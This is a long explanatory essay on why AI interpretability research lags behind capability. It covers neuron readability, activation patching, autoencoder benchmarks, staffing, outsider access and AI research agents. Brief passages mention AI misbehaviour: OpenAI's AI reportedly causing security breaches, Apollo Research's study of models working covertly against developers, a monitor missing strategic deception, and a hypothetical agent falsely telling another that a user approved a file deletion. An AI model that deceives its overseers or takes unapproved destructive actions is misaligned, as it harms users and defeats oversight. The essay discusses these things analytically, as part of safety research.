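Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also used neurons to detect harmful text without any training on labelled examples. This worked better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a trained classifier.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream needs it more because everything that passes between layers has to fit into it. In the neurons, interference from compression would add too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably use up more than the compression saved. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons while researchers who study the stream still need something like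 an autoencoder.

### Goodfire's own test

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored. It examined a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which the neurons in each layer are divided into groups called experts, and a component called a router picks a few experts for each token. The study tested three ways neurons could have been useless for interpretability.

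One possibility was that the model depends on too many weak activations for anyone to follow. For each token, the researchers kept only the strongest activations in the experts and switched off the weakest 92.2%. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, though as with GPT-4's autoencoder, that figure may understate the damage.

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have few enough roles to list. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some were polysemantic, but even these had only a small number of modes.

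The remaining possibility was that no short description would predict what a neuron does. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers then checked in three ways:

- Given a description, a second model judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with a simulation based on the description. In cases of strong activity, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a repair could have fixed.
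- Using the descriptions, agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of these. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so even a vague description of a Colorado neuron would pass easily. The simulation is a harder test because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token, and the researchers score the predictions by their effect on the model. That test covers strong activations, where the descriptions work best. Tigges and colleagues argue that these are also the activations the model depends on most.

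Goodfire has a commercial interest in these findings because it builds products on interpretability, and customers have more reason to buy them if they believe that networks are readable. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced an earlier product built on the method that Cammarata now thinks is unnecessary. The company had retired that demonstration and its programming interface by February 2026, eight months before the essay. Goodfire's commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, and outsiders can check them because the company used open models.

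### Checks by outsiders

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the pruning test on 23 open models. The Goodfire study had left one expert in each layer untouched, an expert that works on every token. Counting that one too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%. If all the active neurons compete for a place, it needs 12% to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. So the original figure was somewhat flattering, though 12% is still a small share.

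The comparison across sizes matters more. Within each family of ordinary models, where every neuron is available for every token, larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the *number* needed for each token still rose:

| Model family | Smallest and largest model tested (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
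|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A network's size affects whether understanding can keep up with capability. Even if every neuron were perfectly readable, explaining one token from the largest Gemma 3 model would still require accounting for 286,000 of them.

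inneratom-ai also found that the router may deserve some of the credit for clean neurons. A neuron in an expert sees only the tokens that the router sends it, which makes its job look narrow. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering method gave neurons that looked almost as selective. Goodfire's model has yet to undergo this check, and its router pays much less attention to what the token is, so the result may not carry over.

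testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern, which is that all such results depend on the texts researchers use. People want interpretability mainly for situations where a model does something unexpected, and a description that fits ordinary documents may fail there. The post proposes trying harder material, such as gibberish, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, and made-up patterns that the model must learn on the spot. It also suggests a useful minimum standard, that an explanation should tell a researcher more about what the model will do than simply reading the prompt would.

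### Ninety per cent and 0.01 per cent

Some researchers objected to the essay's overall account. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

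Potts's complaint about the evidence was stronger in October, when only the essay had been published and Cammarata was calling it a working hypothesis. The November study gave the claim about neurons much better support. But it did less to answer the complaint about the underlying problems, and Hilton's number helps explain why.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% don't necessarily contradict each other, because they may measure different things. Cammarata counts parts that have one main job, while Hilton is talking about how much of a model's inner workings anyone understands, including how the parts work together. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues had labels for all the main features before they knew how the model got to "Austin".

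Understanding most of a network's neurons can still leave few complete explanations. Suppose an explanation works only if every neuron in it has a single function, and each neuron has a 90% chance of that, independently of the others. An explanation with 10 neurons would work 35% of the time, and one with 50 neurons about 0.5% of the time. The real odds are better, because one unclear neuron often doesn't matter. But the largest Gemma 3 model uses 286,000 neurons to process a token, so about 41 billion pairs might interact. Even a complete set of neuron labels would not cover the attention layers, which contain no neurons of this kind.

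Labeling every feature perfectly would not make the connections between them readable. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that features connect through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep them all separate, so some connections are side effects of the overlap and are useless or even harmful to the model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found many connections that went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they joined were never active together. A researcher who read only the weights might mistake a strong connection of this kind for part of the model's reasoning. Turner and colleagues went back to a single-layer transformer to try to learn how to tell such connections from real ones.

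In the Goodfire study, Tigges and colleagues went beyond labeling each neuron and also traced what drives it and what uses its output. This describes a neuron's immediate surroundings but falls far short of explaining a whole answer. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

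## How can researchers tell whether an explanation is correct?

A team that wants a better mathematics model can give every version the same exam and keep the one with the highest score. Interpretability researchers can't do this, because nobody has a list of a model's true features or a record of the steps it really took. This would slow the research even if every neuron were readable. Researchers have to rely on substitute scores, and when a substitute is misleading, they can spend months on a method that isn't improving.

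What they can do is experiment. They can change any number inside a network, run it again and see what happens.

### Copying a value from one run into another

The standard experiment is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as overwriting some of a model's activations with ones saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example with three runs:

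1. The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The researcher saves its activations.
2. The model reads "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome".
3. The model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one position the researcher replaces its activation with the one saved from the first run. The rest of the network computes as usual.

If the third run gives "Paris", the copied activation was enough to change the answer. The effect is often partial. Suppose "Paris" scores 4 points more than "Rome" in the first run and 4 points less in the second. If the patch puts "Paris" 2 points ahead, it has closed 6 of the 8 points between the two runs, or 75%. Repeating the patch at every layer and position shows where the model carries the information.

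Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, taking an activation from an input that lacks the relevant information and patching it into a run in which the model behaves normally. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this tests whether the activation is necessary for the behaviour, while the Eiffel Tower patch tests whether it is sufficient.

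A successful patch, like the California swap in the Dallas example, shows that later parts of the network respond to the activation, but not how the model computed it or exactly what it represents. Patching an activation that represented "Eiffel Tower", "France" or "Paris" might change the answer in the same way.

Failed patches are harder to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the copied value may not fit its new context, that the information may be spread over many activations, or that several circuits may do the same job. One component of a network can also take over when researchers disable another. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) lists this self-repair among the obstacles to reverse-engineering a network because it makes the results of causal tests less clear.

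### What single patches miss

Researchers often build a circuit from patches made one at a time. If patching a component raises the score of the right answer by 0.5, they want to assume that the component still contributes 0.5 when something earlier in the circuit changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that single patches generally can't test this assumption.

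For example, suppose component A feeds component B, so that B's value b is normally twice A's value a, and both start at 0. One explanation is that the output equals b, and a rival is that it equals b + a(b − 2a).

| Experiment | a | b | First explanation predicts | Rival predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A and let B follow | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B alone | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch both | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

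The rival explanation's extra term is zero whenever A keeps its original value or B follows A as usual. A single patch always meets one of these conditions, so researchers can distinguish the explanations only with the double patch.

The problem grows with the size of the circuit. Kadu and colleagues considered formulas that multiply at most three values, with idealised connections like the one above. Single patches could not detect differences along 30.0% of the dimensions of this space of explanations when the circuit had two components, and 71.4% when it had five.

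Interactions between components are a little easier to detect in real networks because those networks are messier. In 185 runs on three language models, Kadu and colleagues always found some evidence of the interactions they were looking for when they patched one component at a time, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible when they patched both components.

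Kadu and colleagues then ran the missing test on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit completes sentences such as "After Priya and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with the name that appears only once. Some attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) identify the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Changing one of the identifying heads altered the effect of a copying head by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so the usual assumption was nearly right in this case. However, the test covered a single connection in a small, old model, and the researchers call the result exploratory because their comparison with other heads was inconclusive.

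### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one explanation may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logic problems such as "exclusive or", where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

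One of the networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try every possible circuit. They found 85 that solved the problem perfectly on their own. Each had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. When the researchers instead started from two candidate algorithms and looked for each in the network, they found perfect matches for both.

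The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The number fell as networks were trained on more logic problems at once, up to about four. A language model does far more tasks than these toy networks, so they may exaggerate how many interpretations it would have.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could handle the Priya-and-Tom type of sentence with every other connection set to zero. They then searched again, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet the model got every sentence right with either one.

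Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for the task, which is well supported, and that these coexist in normal operation, which is less certain. When they removed the first set of connections and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, although 93% of the second set was still in place. So the second set can do the task in isolation, but not when most of the rest of the network is also running. A search through roughly 32,000 connections may find sets that *could* do a task, whether or not the intact model relies on them.

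The study by Bayat Makou and colleagues is a partial reply. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence, using common tokens in some cases and rare ones in others. The circuits looked different, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search had apparently found different redundant routes for the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small models to use two different rules, and the tests correctly distinguished them.

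So two circuit diagrams can differ and still describe the same mechanism. This helps researchers who want to understand the copying task, but it is less helpful to those who want to block a behaviour, since disabling one route may leave others open. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits is very lenient. It keeps all the outgoing connections of every component that feeds the circuit, including those the diagram leaves out. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

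Researchers can also start with an algorithm and train a translator to match its steps to the network's activations. If the translator can be arbitrarily complex, a match is very weak evidence that the network uses that algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, such a translator can match any algorithm perfectly to any network, and reports almost perfect matches even with networks whose weights were random. Restricting the translator to linear maps prevents this, but only makes sense if the network stores its features as directions, which Hewitt disputes.

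### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can usefully check any interpretability method by running it on a random network, which has learned nothing for the method to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Another language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used that description to judge where in a text the feature was active.

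For the larger models, descriptions of features from random copies scored about as well as those from trained models. A random network still passes on information about which word it has received, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word, and such a feature is easy to describe accurately. But in the trained models' later layers, features became less tied to single words, while in the random copies they stayed simple. The score measured how easy a feature was to describe, and Heap and colleagues recommend also measuring how abstract it is.

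A 2026 follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues), randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. It compared normal autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, while the normal ones scored 0.90. The respective scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 and 0.72 for changing one fact without disturbing others.

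The handicap was less severe than it looks from those numbers. The strongest of these versions could move each feature's direction as long as its cosine with the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. That leaves room for a cosine of up to 0.6 with some other, useful direction, so the autoencoder could still learn a good deal. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Even so, if a largely random dictionary scores nearly as well as a trained one on a benchmark, the benchmark can't show that the trained one found the model's real features.

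Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew which features an autoencoder should find. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. TopK, the design that Gao and colleagues used on GPT-4, recovered 43%. These results support Bushnaq's worry that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still miss rare features.

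In a famous neuroscience example of the same mistake, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found apparent signs of social emotion using analyses that were standard at the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives.

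### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Even if nobody can check features against the truth, researchers can test whether the features are useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested them on detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful, a task that matters outside interpretability research.

The team trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts, using Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. Some prompts were harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. Others contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as to count the words. The main test used a further 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that the detectors had never seen. The team expected detectors built on a few autoencoder features to do better on these new prompts, because a detector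 limited to a few clear concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations did better on the new prompts than the autoencoder features. It scored 0.999, which means that it almost always ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Detectors with about 20 features did fit it, but they did worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the gap came from information the autoencoder had lost, since even a full probe did worse on its reconstruction than on the original activations.

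The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless examples contained questions. A detector could therefore have scored well by looking for question marks. The team removed this and other shortcuts before the final comparison, which helped the probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study, found that simpler methods could also catch such problems.

The result doesn't prove that the autoencoder's features are wrong. Smith and colleagues say the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and the probe may have found a useful mixture of many concepts. But the team had predicted what good features would do, and the prediction failed.

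Other work mostly agrees. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at steering models. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared autoencoder features with raw activations for detecting lies in a larger Gemma model and found no clear improvement, although the features helped some probes when the lies occurred alongside other safety-related signals. Autoencoder developers reply that these tests usually have clean labels and little change between training and use. Goodfire argues that such tests may underestimate how well autoencoders work in real products. Smith and colleagues did change the prompts, but their labels were clean, and they acknowledge that autoencoders have sometimes done better when the labels were very poor.

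Probes have continued to perform well too. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that probes could detect harmful intent in 12 models, with only 100 examples of each kind of prompt. It also gives a reason for caution about the score that Smith and colleagues used. A safety classifier already in use scored 0.94 on it, but caught only 30% of harmful prompts when set to flag no more than 1% of harmless ones.

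### Checking the benchmarks

Developers of sparse autoencoders have a standard set of tests, SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its measures and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. At some settings, these two gave autoencoders lower scores the longer they trained. Scores from one of the two also varied by 23% at a common setting when Chanin reran it on the same autoencoder with different random seeds.

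The best measure used 113 datasets, up from five in an older version, but it still struggled to separate similar designs, which is what developers usually need to do. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, and on many of the measures a different variant scored highest each time. A developer who ran the comparison once on those measures would choose a variant more or less at random, and other researchers might then build on it. Capability benchmarks are noisy too, but a mathematics exam doesn't lower a model's score for learning more mathematics, whereas some interpretability measures can penalise improvement.

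### Better tests

The most direct remedy is for researchers to build a network with a mechanism they already know and see whether a method finds it, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with their two rules. The planted faults that Amodei describes serve the same purpose, although anything planted may be easier to find than something that arose naturally. Chen and colleagues add that such tests can mark a circuit as wrong for differing from the planted one, even if it works equally well.

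Researchers can test an explanation's predictions even when they don't already know the correct explanation. If a single direction in a model's activations controls its refusals, removing that direction should make the model answer requests it would normally refuse. *From Approximation to Emergence* sets a demanding standard for circuits. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to examples the researchers didn't use to find the circuit. The last requirement is especially important because, according to *Certified Circuits* (2026), swapping the original examples for equivalent ones can produce a very different circuit.

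Comparisons with simple baselines take little effort and would have prevented some disappointments. A new autoencoder should clearly beat Korznikov's partly random ones, and any detector should beat a linear probe. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, also want papers to be more open about their reasoning. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, nor did any in a larger audit of 30. They argue that a good test score doesn't rule out other explanations.

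Google DeepMind now relies most on practical tasks. Its team spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders' reconstruction scores and says it learned far more from trying to use the autoencoders. But practical tasks can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could pass a benchmark and miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more broadly that judging work against simple baselines rewards beating them, whether or not the work produces any understanding. That would be a serious problem if usefulness were the only test, but Google DeepMind also accepts a successful prediction about a model as a practical result. Its approach therefore leaves room for explanations, as long as researchers can say what those explanations predict.

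### Do other sciences need an answer key?

Biologists also have no known correct explanation of a cell to check their own against. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems, yet biologists "seem undaunted".

This is a good reason to think that interpretability can make progress without an answer key. In some ways, interpretability researchers are better off than biologists. They can record every activation, repeat an experiment exactly and change one number without touching anything else. But the dead salmon shows that other sciences also need controls to catch false discoveries, and Heap and colleagues published their control for autoencoders after the method had already spread through the field.

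Rival explanations are a harder problem. Méloux and colleagues note that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world differently. Physicists can accept both because the two formulations make the same predictions. Chen's two sets of connections agree on one kind of sentence, but that is little reason to expect them to agree on others.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could never have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. This is a fair argument for funding basic research without demanding quick results, but it does little to help a company that has to decide this month whether a model is safe to release.

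## Do staff, money, access and changing models explain the delay?

Superposition and the lack of known correct answers to check explanations against would slow interpretability research on any budget. But the field is also small, most of its researchers can't examine the internals of the most capable models, and developers often release new models before anyone has finished studying the old ones. It matters how much of the delay these last three causes explain, because companies and governments could do something about them.

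### A few hundred people

The most specific headcounts come from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an online catalogue of research agendas. Its entry *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one) work on circuits and similar attempts to recover a model's algorithms. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), another entry, gives 30 to 60 for lighter tools such as probes and steering.

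That makes 130 to 260 people, though the estimate is very rough. The two groups may overlap, since Lee Sharkey appears in both. It also isn't clear who counts as a member, since the names under pragmatic interpretability include Amodei, who runs a company, and the philosopher David Chalmers.

Roughly 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety of any kind in 2025. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees that year, and although many of them didn't build models, it was only one of several large developers. The safety workforce was growing by about 21% a year, and the capabilities workforce probably by 30–40%. At 35%, the ratio of capabilities to safety workers would double in a little over six years.

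Money is harder to compare, because spending on interpretability has to be guessed. According to Latent Space's *Claude Code’s Next Era* (2026), a podcast episode with an Anthropic engineer, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May 2026 and passed $65 billion in July. If each of 260 interpretability researchers cost $1 million a year in pay and computing time, the field would cost $260 million, or 0.4% of Anthropic's July figure. At $5 million each, it would be 2%. Revenue isn't the same as spending on new models, but developers could afford a much larger field.

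A field this small will have a backlog. Ten times as many people could trace roughly ten times as many prompts, but they still wouldn't know which of two rival circuits a model uses. On these headcount estimates, about three times as many people were trying to reverse-engineer networks as were building practical tools, so a shortage of dependable probes may partly reflect what researchers chose to work on.

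### Working from the outside

White-box methods need a model's weights, so outsiders mostly study open models, whose weights are public. Even these can take a lot of memory and storage to study. A model with 35 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes 70 gigabytes of memory just to load. Saving 4,096 activations per token at one layer, for a billion tokens, takes about 8 terabytes of storage, also at two bytes each. Researchers can recompute the activations when needed instead of storing them, but that takes more processor time.

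Using a dictionary that someone else has already trained is much cheaper than training a new one, which helps explain why old models stay popular with researchers. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current AI agents do interpretability research. The agents studied Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model for which Google had published a large set of trained autoencoders.

Much of the field is in this position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, has more than 20 authors. Most are at universities, and only one lists an affiliation with a frontier developer.

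Outsiders do get some help. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released code for their improved tool, which finds concepts a model is about to express, and a demonstration on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Anyone can now try a recent method on a recent model, though not on Claude.

Developers can also give outsiders internal access. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. Two months later the company announced a pilot with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes Goodfire's role as analysing model internals and helping to monitor and debug training runs.

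The pilot provides less access than promised. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but reaches the same conclusion about access, and adds that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's findings are mainly meant for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

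The visits are also short. Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The research organisation Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Reviewing those tests is useful, but it isn't interpretability research.

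Better access would let outsiders properly check what companies publish about their own models, but it probably wouldn't remove the delay. The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have the weights of their companies' best models, and neither team can fully explain how any of those models works.

### When the model changes first

Anthropic released Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in August. By late September it had released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. An assessor who spent four months studying one of these models could easily finish after the company had replaced it.

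A dictionary or probe is made for one set of weights, but it may still work after a small update. A newly trained model needs a new one, though researchers can automate much of the retraining. Changes in model design are harder to handle. If the router in a mixture-of-experts model is part of the reason its neurons seem easy to interpret, as inneratom-ai suspects, a result about them may not hold in a model without a router. Barez and colleagues also list applying findings beyond transformers as an open problem.

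People also use models differently now. Many studies of language models explain how a model picks a single next token, as *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points out, while users want long answers. The Dallas example needed one token, but a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning makes 10,000 such choices, and each depends on the text before it. A mistake at token 300 may do no visible harm until token 9,000. Even a perfect trace of that later token could lead back only to an earlier sentence, which would need its own trace.

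Behavior is also harder to explain when several agents work together. Suppose one agent tells a second that a user has approved a file deletion, and the second deletes the file. A trace of the second agent might show that it relied on the message, but people would want to know why the first agent sent it. Finding out could require activations from both models, perhaps made by different companies.

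Some findings do carry over to later models. In March 2025, researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes, and 14 months later a different method revealed the same behavior in Opus 4.6. Old results can be a good guide to what to look for in a new model, provided they are checked again in that model.

### What an explanation is worth

Better training often makes a model better at programming, translation and tax questions at once, and the developer can charge for all three. An explanation of a model's behavior usually applies to a much narrower range of tasks. For example, tracing some of Claude's wrong answers to a refusal feature did not improve its programming.

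Interpretability also competes with simpler ways of changing a model. Developers can rewrite the prompt or train the model a little more, and in *AXBENCH* these often beat interpretability methods. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* reports that even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. It also cites a 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that other researchers do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas rather than for changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model.

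All this suggests that companies will underinvest in interpretability, but they haven't ignored it. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (November 2026). OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI, and Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times. Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Mowshowitz relays that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

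Five billion dollars is roughly a month of Anthropic's revenue at the July rate, so this would have been a serious purchase even for a large developer. It is good evidence that a company will pay to understand its models after an embarrassing incident. It is less clear whether a company would pay as much for basic research without one. The purchase would also have moved researchers between employers without adding any to the field, although it would have given them a frontier model to work on.

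### Proposals for public money

Governments can fund research that offers low private returns. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that the United States make interpretability a strategic priority in its national plan for AI research, which is meant to cover work that industry is likely to neglect because it doesn't bring quick profits. Congress would then fund grants, prizes and tax credits. The memo also suggests advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone develops it.

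Two other proposals need less new money. In the first, agencies such as DARPA, the US military's research agency, would sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to look for weaknesses in systems meant for high-stakes uses, then try to fix them with interpretability tools. In the second, federal buyers would prefer more interpretable systems, for example by counting a lack of understanding of how a system works as part of its cost.

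A problem with several of these schemes is that they need a way to tell good interpretability from bad. An advance market commitment has to specify what the buyer will accept. If a government had promised in 2023 to buy autoencoders that recovered 98% of a model's loss, it would have had to accept OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder despite its flaws. The procurement rule has the same problem. Grants and research agreements seem better for now because they can fund work on the measurements themselves.

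### Can AI agents do the research?

AI systems could supply the missing labour more cheaply than any grant programme. Researchers already use them to label features. Tan and colleagues set ten agents a harder task, asking each to find which of a layer's 131,072 features best represented a given concept.

To find a feature for the concept "Portuguese", an agent writes some texts in Portuguese and some in English *about* Portuguese, then looks for a feature that is active only on the texts in Portuguese. It can revise its texts and compare features as often as it likes before submitting one. Tan and colleagues scored the submitted feature on how strongly it responded to the concept, how well it separated the concept from similar texts, and how well it steered the model. They ran 20 such tasks and compared the agents' features with ones that human experts had selected.

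The best agent, built on the Chinese model Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, against 85.6 for the experts. Agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding a feature that separated the right texts from the wrong ones, where the top agent score was 92.9 and the experts scored 98.9. They were much worse at finding a feature that steered the model. When the output was rated from 0 to 4 on how much it was about the concept, the best agent's features raised the rating by about 1.3 points more than a control did, and the experts' features raised it by 2.3 points more than the control.

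The comparison is a bit unfair to the agents. Their search tool reported only activations, so they had to submit a feature without seeing how it steered the model, while some of the experts' features came from a public list of features chosen for steering. But the agents also made their own mistakes, such as misreading measurements and confusing a document's format with its subject.

General ability seems to help, since agents that ranked higher on a broad index of AI capability also tended to rank higher here (correlation 0.8). The agents included Claude Opus 5 but not Opus 5.5 or GPT-6, so a repeat today would probably give higher scores.

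Agents that do open-ended research are harder to judge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that designed its own experiments to work out what each component of a circuit did. Its results looked competitive with those of human researchers, but agreement with the published human explanations was a poor test. An agent might match those explanations because they were in its training data, and a mismatch could mean that the explanations were wrong.

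Agents can also help check research. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that examines a study's code and data as well as its text. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and raised 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. In a field where weak tests have stayed in use for years, this may matter more than faster discovery. The agent can catch a result that doesn't follow from its own data, but it can't settle whether the field is using the right tests.

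### Faster research on faster models

But AI agents also speed up the development of new models. Suppose a study takes 12 months, the middle of the 6 to 18 months that Lindsey gives as the medium term for Anthropic's research to affect safety work. If a new model appears every 4 months, the findings arrive three generations late. If AI halves both times, the study takes 6 months and a new model appears every 2, so the findings are still three generations late.

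In general, if a study takes T months and a new model appears every R months, and AI makes studies *a* times as fast and releases *b* times as fast, then

delay in generations = (T / R) × (b / a)

| Studies | Releases | Study time | Time between models | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | No faster | 12 months | 4 months | 3 generations |
| Twice as fast | Twice as fast | 6 months | 2 months | 3 generations |
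| Four times as fast | Twice as fast | 3 months | 2 months | 1.5 generations |
| Twice as fast | Four times as fast | 6 months | 1 month | 6 generations |

AI closes the gap only if it helps interpretability more than it helps capability. There is reason to expect this for simple work, because tracing how a model processes a prompt has taken a lot of skilled human time and comparatively little computing power. Cheap AI labour should therefore help a great deal, and thousands of agents can label features at once. A large training run, by contrast, takes weeks however skilled its planners are.

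AI agents may hinder work on deeper explanations, because there are no known correct answers to compare against and agents may produce convincing mistakes faster than anyone can check them. So AI is likely to shorten the delay in reading single properties first, and may initially do little for predictions about new situations. Developers could also shorten the delay by releasing models less often, which is part of why AI systems that help build their successors have become a policy issue.

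### Testing whether money is the bottleneck

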